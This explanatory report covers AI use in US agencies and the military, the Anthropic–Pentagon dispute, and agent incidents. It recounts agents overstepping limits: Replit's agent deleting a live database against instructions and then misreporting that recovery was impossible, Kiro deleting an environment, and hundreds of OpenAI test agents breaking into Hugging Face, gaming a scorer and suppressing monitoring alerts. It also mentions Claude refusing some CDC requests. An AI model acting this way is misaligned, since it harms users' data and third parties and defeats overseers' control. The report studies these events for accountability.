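Elsa runs in an environment approved at FedRAMP's most demanding level. The agency said human experts verify all inputs, analysis and use of the results. If experts check everything, they lose much of the time Elsa saves, but if they check only some of it, the safeguard is weaker than the agency described.

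The State Department's chatbot, StateChat, started by translating and answering questions about the department's manual. Briefly's *State Department hopes to use agentic AI to assist employee tasks* quotes the chief information officer as wanting the chatbot to tell employees how much leave they have and then "put in my leave slip", which would require it to act in a different system. By the department's own estimate, which another official gave in October 2026, the chatbot already saved people about two hours a week, or about 5% of a working week.

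### Fewer staff and less supervision

The administration argued mainly that AI would make agencies "more agile, cost-effective, and efficient", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The federal chief information officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for a widening gap in adoption, according to the White House (2025). Officials also cited international competition. Trump wrote in a December 2025 order that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI, as GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reported. Competition with China, the obvious rival, is a weak reason to put chatbots in benefits offices. At a dollar per agency, the sales gave the companies many new users but did little to finance American AI development.

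Efficiency is a better reason to adopt AI, but it conflicts with human oversight. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quoted Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, who said his agency no longer had the resources to keep a person involved in AI tasks. He wanted agents to do the work and report back, but only with "minimal privileges", continuous monitoring and a well-protected network. He also thought the country needed more AI regulation. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, still favoured having a human in the loop. He compared AI to a gun given to a child, with the adult responsible for the consequences.

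Rojas was speaking at a conference, not announcing policy. But he had identified a real problem. The staff shortages that make AI attractive also leave fewer people to supervise it. Brookings found that the early 2025 workforce cuts may have pushed out recently hired AI specialists, because new employees are easier to dismiss.

GAO has mostly criticised agencies' management of AI. In an earlier review, it made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies and told 15 of them to fix their AI inventories. GAO has also recommended government-wide guidance on AI and privacy, and still lists that recommendation as open.

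### Did agents need a new approval?

OMB's 2025 memo covers AI at every level of autonomy, including agents, but it doesn't make the change from assistant to agent a reason for a new approval. However, an agency's assessment of a high-impact system must set out how the agency will reassess the system after a "significant modification", a change to the system or its use that makes earlier evaluations misleading. If the benefits office let its AI recommend denials and later let it issue them, the office would very likely have to reassess the system. The State Department could let StateChat file leave slips without a reassessment, because StateChat isn't high-impact with or without that ability.

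There is a good argument for this distinction, because a system that only reads text can matter more to people than one that acts. FedScoop reported that two tools at the Department of Health and Human Services search for job descriptions and grants that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity programmes. These tools could affect someone's livelihood, while a mistaken leave slip is easy to correct.

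But the harm an agent can do also depends on what it can access. OMB's definition of AI risk leaves out the confidentiality of the data that goes into a model, so an attack like EchoLeak, which made Microsoft's Copilot leak company files, would mainly fall under the security authorisation. Security reviewers might well examine a new connection to sensitive records, but they would do so under general rules for information systems.

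In May 2026, the government's cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners published guidance on adopting AI agents carefully. IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Weekly Roundup* (2026) called it the first federal document dedicated to the cybersecurity risks of autonomous agents. The FDA had given all its employees access to agents five months earlier.

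## How did AI models enter US defense systems, and why was that contested?

The White House's rules for AI in civilian agencies don't cover national security systems. Limits on the military's use of AI models came partly from Pentagon policies and partly from AI companies' terms for customers. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two of its terms, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security.

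### The companies relax their rules

OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until January 2024, when the company removed those words but kept a ban on using the models to harm people or develop weapons. In June, Anthropic announced exceptions to its own rules that let selected government agencies use Claude for work such as analysing foreign intelligence. Meta opened its Llama models to the US military in November, and in February 2025 Google dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons.

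Claude reached classified networks before rival models. In November 2024, Anthropic and Amazon partnered with Palantir, a maker of data-analysis software for armies and spy agencies, to offer Claude to US intelligence and military agencies inside Palantir's platform. From March 2025, the military also used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. That summer, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

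Anthropic had to pass several checks, which Judge Rita Lin, who later heard the company's lawsuit, listed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance, and officials separately approved Claude for sensitive unclassified data. Anthropic's terms already banned both uses that the company and the Pentagon later fought over, and nobody at the Pentagon treated the ban as a security risk.

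### What Anthropic could control

Anthropic restricts the commercial version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to refuse some requests, runs software that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and makes customers agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov has weaker versions of all three. Its monitoring software gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't intervene. By January 2026, the usage policy for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still banned "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

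Anthropic had no technical way to enforce this ban, according to Judge Lin. It couldn't see what the military asked Claude, or change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. Anthropic relied on the customer's promise to observe the two limits, and would have learned of a violation only if somebody told it.

### GenAI.mil and office work

In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website for its more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors to use commercial AI models. At first it offered only Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT had gone through months of security testing by then, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

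All three models on GenAI.mil are cleared for sensitive but not classified data. The Pentagon described the military version of ChatGPT as a tool for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

The department's use of generative AI grew quickly. About 80,000 people there were using it when President Trump's second term began, according to a senior official's conference remarks reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). By early July 2026, GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026).

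The September figures conflict. The official at Harper's conference still put total users at 1.7 million, about 500,000 of whom used AI nearly every day. In the same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher number for a single week from another top official. Weekly users can't outnumber total users, so the 1.7 million was probably an old figure, or the two officials were counting different things.

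Officials also disagree about whether GenAI.mil has agents. Earlier in 2026, one said that staff had built 100,000 of them, and in July members of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil task force were training sailors in Hawaii to build them. But in September, another official with access to the site said, "I can't build agents" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The official said the site had no API and couldn't work inside an email inbox. The official paid for Claude at home and could use it to do four hours of government work in 20 minutes.

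They may mean different things by "agent". ChatGPT on GenAI.mil lets people make custom versions of the chatbot for repeated tasks, such as filling out travel forms. Someone could reasonably call that an agent, but unless it can use tools over several steps, it is closer to a saved set of instructions. Most of the 100,000 are probably this simpler kind, since an agent that can't reach an inbox or connect to other software can't do much. If so, GenAI.mil gave a huge number of people access to an AI model that had little power to act.

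### Maven and classified work

Palantir built the Maven Smart System to combine intelligence from many sources and help commanders find and choose targets. Harper reported in September that more than 100,000 personnel use it. Until 2026 its users relied on Claude.

The US military relied heavily on Claude for targeting in Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. The newspaper credited Claude with enabling more than 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours. The strike count doesn't show how much Claude contributed to each choice or how carefully people checked its work.

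Helping a person choose targets is different from lethal autonomous warfare. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas described lethal autonomous warfare as an AI system identifying a target, deciding that the conditions for an attack had been met, and firing. Anthropic's terms prohibited this but did not prohibit the use in Maven.

### How the dispute unfolded

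In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then spent three months exchanging emails and draft contracts with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. Two episodes made the Pentagon more suspicious. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its limits. After the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Michael learned that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that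 Anthropic had no objection to that use.

On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered staff to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 pm on the 27th to accept the terms. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th.

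At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He also said Anthropic would continue serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The evidence behind it was a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here." They didn't reach a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

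### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic needed two lawsuits because Hegseth had acted under two laws. Congress requires challenges to actions under the newer law to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | A 2010 law on military national security systems | A 2018 law on information technology that agencies buy |
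| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon acted over a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

Judge Lin found that the government had mostly abandoned its main security argument. Michael's memo had warned of hidden backdoors, but Anthropic showed that it had no access to models the military had installed. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining argument was that the government couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of its hostile conduct in the press. Lin thought the government's behaviour contradicted this. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential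 to national security days before he called it a threat, and in April the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

At the D.C. Circuit, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had signalled concern about unpredictable models in May. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In September they accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but ruled that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had no kill switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and the judges thought the military couldn't be expected to keep using an old one forever.

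Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She pointed out that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious tampering, and read it as covering only deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

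The two courts' definitions of a supply chain risk are compatible, since the laws use different words and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin on the narrower one, but the courts disagree about free speech. Katsas relied on the fact that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon gave it more work, and that Hegseth acted only when the company refused the contract term, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). This timeline is strong evidence about what set off the break, but it explains less well why Hegseth told military contractors to stop even their unrelated business with Anthropic, a ban that Lin found the 2010 law didn't authorise.

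On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but they make a rehearing more likely than usual.

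### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials, rather than a company, should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither can do much about a company's terms of service. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) was the only outside group to file a brief for the government at the D.C. Circuit. AFPI's Joel Thayer argued that a company can decline the government's business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

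The argument is stronger because the Pentagon had let itself depend on one supplier. Suppose commanders using Claude in an operation are unsure whether a task counts as autonomous warfare. If they have to ask Anthropic, the company has influence over the operation even if it nearly always says yes. If they don't ask, they may learn later that Anthropic thinks they broke the contract. An army in the middle of a war can't spend months settling that disagreement in court, as a business could.

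Claude's training could also cause problems that no contract mentioned. In 2025 the model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Judge Lin saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. Katsas, however, treated past refusals as evidence that Claude might not do what the military needed. A refusal could have much worse consequences for soldiers under fire than for a health agency.

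But these are mainly reasons to choose a different supplier, and they do little to justify a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs and spies out of government computers. Everyone involved agreed that the Pentagon could switch suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so.

### Anthropic's case

Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Language models make mistakes, and the risk grows when they act with little supervision. A hypothetical system that classified 1,000 targets a day with 99% accuracy would get about 10 wrong each day, and with nobody checking, each error could lead to a strike on the wrong people. Hegseth himself called Anthropic's concerns "understandable".

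The government's lawyers unintentionally gave this argument some support. At a July hearing, they called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not easily check them, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). If officials can't inspect a model well enough to rule out sabotage, they also can't confirm by inspection that it will recognise a school bus.

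Anthropic's complaint about surveillance concerned the law. Amodei told Michael that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". For instance, an agency might lawfully hold separate records of people's locations, public posts and purchases. When analysts had to read all of these, they could follow only a few people. A model could assemble a profile of everyone in a city, and each step might still be legal. A promise to stay within the law therefore gives limited protection against uses that lawmakers never considered.

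A contract is a poor substitute for a law, though, because it binds only one customer of one company. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" that had never raised these concerns. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called that deal's safeguards "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract.

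Anthropic's limit on weapons also would have allowed a wide range of uses in which a person remained involved but approved targets out of habit. In Anthropic's own experiment with Claude Code, people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Officers choosing targets have far more training and far more reason to care than those testers did, but their approval might also become a habit if they had to approve hundreds of targets a day.

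### Was the earlier integration debated?

The two disputed uses meet the four tests for a threshold better than almost anything else in this history. Anthropic had named both as lines in its contracts before the dispute began. Amodei and Hegseth each made an explicit decision, and they argued about it in public. Once the case reached the D.C. Circuit, 149 former judges, retired military officers, civil liberties groups and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs on Anthropic's side.

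The last test is whether the decision came with conditions that could have failed, which is harder to apply. Amodei said that autonomous weapons were beyond "what today's technology can safely and reliably do", which implies that better technology might change his answer. In the exchanges that Lin described, neither side proposed an error rate or a trial that would settle the matter. They mostly argued about who should judge. Lin wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that the Pentagon thought it, "not a private company", should decide which functions were safe.

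The military's use of AI had caused a similar argument once before. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against its work on the original Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies.

Language models entered the military with much less argument. Journalists and researchers criticised OpenAI's rule change in January 2024, and that May nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to stop working for militaries. After the Pentagon awarded the 2025 contracts, experts told DefenseScoop they worried about transparency and unforeseen risks. These objections don't seem to have led the Pentagon or its suppliers to publicly defend bringing the models into military use before doing so.

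Officials made formal decisions about Claude, and Anthropic could have failed the 18-month vetting. But the vetting and the cloud approvals assessed whether Anthropic and its systems could keep secrets, much as security reviews at civilian agencies do. They weren't designed to settle whether a language model should help choose targets. Claude came closest to the use of force through Maven, which drew far less public debate than two uses that Anthropic had already ruled out.

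### Taking Claude out again

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until about the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. By June the department had finished roughly two thirds of the work, according to MeriTalk. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven had switched "months ago". The Pentagon slightly missed its deadline, but it replaced the main AI model in its classified systems in little more than half a year, partly during a war.

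That is faster than many people would have expected, and it weakens the claim that organisations can't remove an AI model once they depend on it. Michael told Vincent that the change had "been great" and that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, though he had good reason to make the change sound easy. He also admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of what happened with Anthropic, because any supplier can fall behind.

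After the president ordered the government to stop using Claude, the military kept using it against Iran, which suggests that commanders couldn't do without it at short notice. If a department found a dangerous fault in its only model, it might not have six months to replace it.

The Pentagon also showed that it could change suppliers by replacing Claude with other language models. It didn't try working without AI again, which would be much harder if planners have come to rely on a model to choose targets at the speed of the Iran campaign. In September, a senior official said the department would also put the most advanced models on its secret and top secret networks.

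## Was access narrowed after agents overstepped it?

Replit, Amazon and OpenAI each restricted what their agents could reach after an incident. An agent did damage at Replit in July 2025, another had a part in an outage at Amazon that December, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. None of the three companies gave up on agents, and both Replit and OpenAI released more capable ones within about two months. The Pentagon, by contrast, removed Claude because of a contract dispute, not because the model had done any damage.

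### Replit's live database

Replit runs a service where people build and host apps by describing them to an AI agent. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. The agent could run commands on the live database because Replit did not yet automatically give the agent a separate development copy. Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes without his permission, but it deleted the database, including records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

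The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. If he had believed the agent, the false report would have done more lasting harm than the deletion.

Some programmers blamed Lemkin for giving an agent access to live data, although he had given it a clear instruction and Replit was selling the product to people who weren't programmers. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, accepted responsibility, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered a refund. Within days, Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically. It also promised easier restoration from backups and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

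The separation was a better safeguard than Lemkin's instruction because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. Replit introduced it as a lasting change to the product. In September, Replit also released Agent 3, which could work on its own for up to 200 minutes. Within a few months, Replit had both reduced the agent's access to live data and increased its autonomy. The two decisions are compatible, since an agent is safer to leave unsupervised if it can't reach anything valuable.

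### Amazon's "user error"

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and its own engineers use. In December 2025, engineers let Kiro make changes to a system behind Cost Explorer, a tool that shows Amazon's cloud customers what they spend. The Financial Times, citing unnamed employees, reported two months later that Kiro had decided to delete and recreate the environment, and that service was interrupted for 13 hours.

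By default, Kiro requests authorisation before it acts. In this case it had an engineer's permissions, which were broader than Amazon had intended, and nobody else had to approve the change.

Amazon called this "user error, not AI error". It said someone had configured the access controls wrongly, and the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also pointed out that the interruption affected one service in one region. Afterwards, Amazon required a second person's review for access to live systems, and announced no end date for this requirement.

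The permissions were at fault, as Amazon said, but Kiro may have been too. Someone gave it too much access, and, if the employees' account is accurate, it then deleted the environment to do its job. An experienced engineer with the same permissions probably wouldn't have done something so drastic. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it had a reason to blame the settings.

In March 2026, after outages on its shopping site, Amazon imposed 90 days of extra checks on changes to its most important retail systems, according to Business Insider. Amazon said that only one of those outages involved an AI tool.

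### 290 reports of damaged files

Many less famous cases have also been reported. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most (205) came from GitHub, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software flaws. The reports cover 13 products, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61).

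The researchers sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its work.

Agents overwrote files in 44% of the incidents and attacks, deleted files in 39%, and leaked secrets such as passwords in the other 17%. In 42% of cases, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, because "~" is command-line shorthand for that directory.

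In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11% it gave a false account, as Replit's agent had. Of the cases where the reports showed whether users could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss.

People's attempts to limit agents sometimes made things worse. One user switched off delete protection so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Zhong and colleagues found that the software around the model, which is supposed to enforce limits, contributed to 218 of the 290 reports. The model's own mistakes contributed to 168, and problems with human review to 105. (One report can have several causes.)

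These figures describe only the reports, so they can't show how often agents damage files. Millions of people use coding agents, and nobody knows how many of their sessions went wrong. People are more likely to report a wiped drive than a slightly damaged file, and they can't report a leak they never notice. Claude Code may lead the list only because it has many users who file public complaints. The 49 demonstrated attacks, which often came from security researchers, probably make leaks look more common than they are in ordinary use.

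In 80 of the 290 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. About a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions also began that way in the summer of 2026. If the proportion was similar across all these products, automatic approval would appear in many reports even if it added no risk. The reports end in March 2026, the month Anthropic introduced auto mode, so they provide almost no evidence about how safe that mode is.

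Zhong and colleagues used the study to argue for a file system they had designed. It holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them, and asks permission before the agent reads anything sensitive. In 8 of 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed the damage and undid it themselves. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions. A similar system would have helped Lemkin, but it can't recall a sent email or undo an attack on someone else's computer.

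### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release. Each agent could run code on an isolated computer and install software packages through an internal service, but had no direct internet access. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. To measure the models' full abilities, it had left off many of the safeguards it uses for customers.

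METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with one another. Around 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the agents had also accessed five customer datasets. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

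When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it said the models had been looking for solutions to the test. METR found that the models were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many already had an answer they had obtained by cheating, but their written reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to reject it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer and would have accepted theirs, so the attack did nothing to improve their scores.

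Unsolvable tasks seem to have contributed a lot. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents also influenced one another. Redwood Research's edition of the same report (2026) counts 533 agents that were active on the shared message board during the attack. A few refused to take part, but more than 90% quickly joined in, even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task and unethical.

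METR's account is the best independent evidence, but it has gaps. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, which excluded the first signs of trouble in May and the later intrusion into its own systems. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, though they described those agents as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It stood by its conclusions, but acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators had affected some of its editing and redaction decisions.

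### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI had several chances to narrow the agents' access before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed unapproved internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.

On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI took the affected service offline, revoked credentials and tightened the rules. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but these first restrictions failed and agents were back on the internet the next day. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

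OpenAI accepted that the incident "should never have occurred" and called it a warning shot. Officials in several states wanted more, and the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced their joint demand for answers, although it wrongly described the research model as one OpenAI had released.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reported that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026), he also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents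 in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

California wants OpenAI to pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, give up any profits from the alleged violations, and change its practices under binding court orders. The penalties would be small for a company of OpenAI's size unless a court counted a huge number of violations. The orders matter more because OpenAI couldn't lift them itself. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Even if that is true, it is a weak defence against the charge that OpenAI ignored its own warnings. No court has ruled on the allegations.

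### What OpenAI restricted, and for how long

OpenAI's restrictions after the attack went much further than those of early July:

| What OpenAI restricted | What became of it |
|---|---|
| The ExploitGym test | Stopped on 19–20 July and still off in late August |
| The research model behind most of the attack | Shut down by 25 July and locked in restricted storage |
| Outside network access for the affected research systems | Cut off at first, then partly restored under tighter rules |
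| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Paused for two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August |

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many projects involving GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would also stay paused until they met a tougher security standard. That is a real condition, though OpenAI both set the standard and decided who had met it. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had replaced credentials, tightened controls on its servers and arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes.

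OpenAI also now requires automated monitors to check the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in training or testing. If a severe alert comes in and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when staff saw the alert and let the test continue.

OpenAI estimated that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI also reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as Bonta pointed out in the lawsuit.

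It isn't clear how much the Hugging Face break-in contributed to the new safeguards. It may have affected their timing more than OpenAI's decision to add them. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). It had separately concluded that Astra's hacking ability might be dangerous enough to require a pause under the company's safety rules. A week later, OpenAI gave both the break-in and Astra as reasons for strengthening its safeguards.

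OpenAI released Astra a few weeks late. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that OpenAI was starting the release with a small group of organisations, and the company released the model more widely later that month. Customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout this period.

### Narrower access, wider autonomy

Of these agents, only OpenAI's research model was withdrawn for good. The companies mostly closed off the place where the damage had happened, then added a reviewer or a monitor. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as slowing some releases in August, but added that "neither is stopping".

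On 14 August, 24 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code. Anthropic made the change because of approval fatigue. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test without their usual safeguards, which is a very different situation from a programmer's ordinary session. The dates therefore don't show that Anthropic ignored the lesson of the break-in.

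The incident provides some support for automatic review. OpenAI ran Codex's Auto-review on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. In another preliminary test, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software it uses for customers. Both results come from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments. But people could not realistically have approved each action taken by tens of thousands of agents running at once.

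## Do safety frameworks and laws set a limit on autonomy?

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. That level is a limit on capability, which requires the company to add safeguards or stop once a model can do a certain thing. By contrast, a shop that lets its agent refund no more than $50 has set a limit on connection, which restricts what an AI system can reach however good the model is.

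Limits on capability and limits on access can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. A mediocre model with the password to a hospital's records would pass any test for dangerous abilities, while a highly capable model that can only answer questions might fail one. The leading AI companies' frameworks consist almost entirely of capability limits. Lawmakers have added some rules based on an AI system's purpose, but very few on what it can access.

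### The pause letter

The best-known demand for a limit on AI was an open letter dated 22 March 2023, one day before ChatGPT got plugins. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the labs refused. The institute did not ask for limits on what GPT-4 itself could connect to, so OpenAI could have complied fully and still launched plugins.

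The signatories had good reasons to focus on training. They feared abilities that nobody had predicted, which seemed more likely to come from a larger model than from connecting an existing one to other programs. Only a few companies could train such a model, and they needed huge data centres, so outsiders would have had some chance of checking that they had stopped. Nobody could have tracked all the programs that developers were already connecting to GPT-4.

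### What the companies track now

Companies later wrote capability limits into their own policies. The main policies are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). All three have levels for biological weapons, but the levels described below concern AI research and AI acting without human involvement.

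| Company and level | What reaches it | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | A model as useful as giving each researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Strengthens security |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | "Fully automated AI R&D", shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed | Halts further development until it has specified good enough safeguards |
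| OpenAI, long-range autonomy (under research) | A model that can carry out a long attack "without being directed by a human" | May require a report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model is also High or Critical in a tracked category |
| Anthropic, high-stakes settings | AI that is "highly relied on", has "extensive access to sensitive assets" and could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Publishes reports on the AI's abilities, its behaviour, the monitoring and the risk |
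| Anthropic, automated research | Models that could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", or AI progress at twice its usual rate | Pursues ambitious security projects, logs all critical AI development, tests alignment and publishes a report that an outsider reviews |
| Google, stealth and situational awareness | A model able to evade basic oversight, so that "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" | Assesses the risk regularly and adds safeguards if it is too high |
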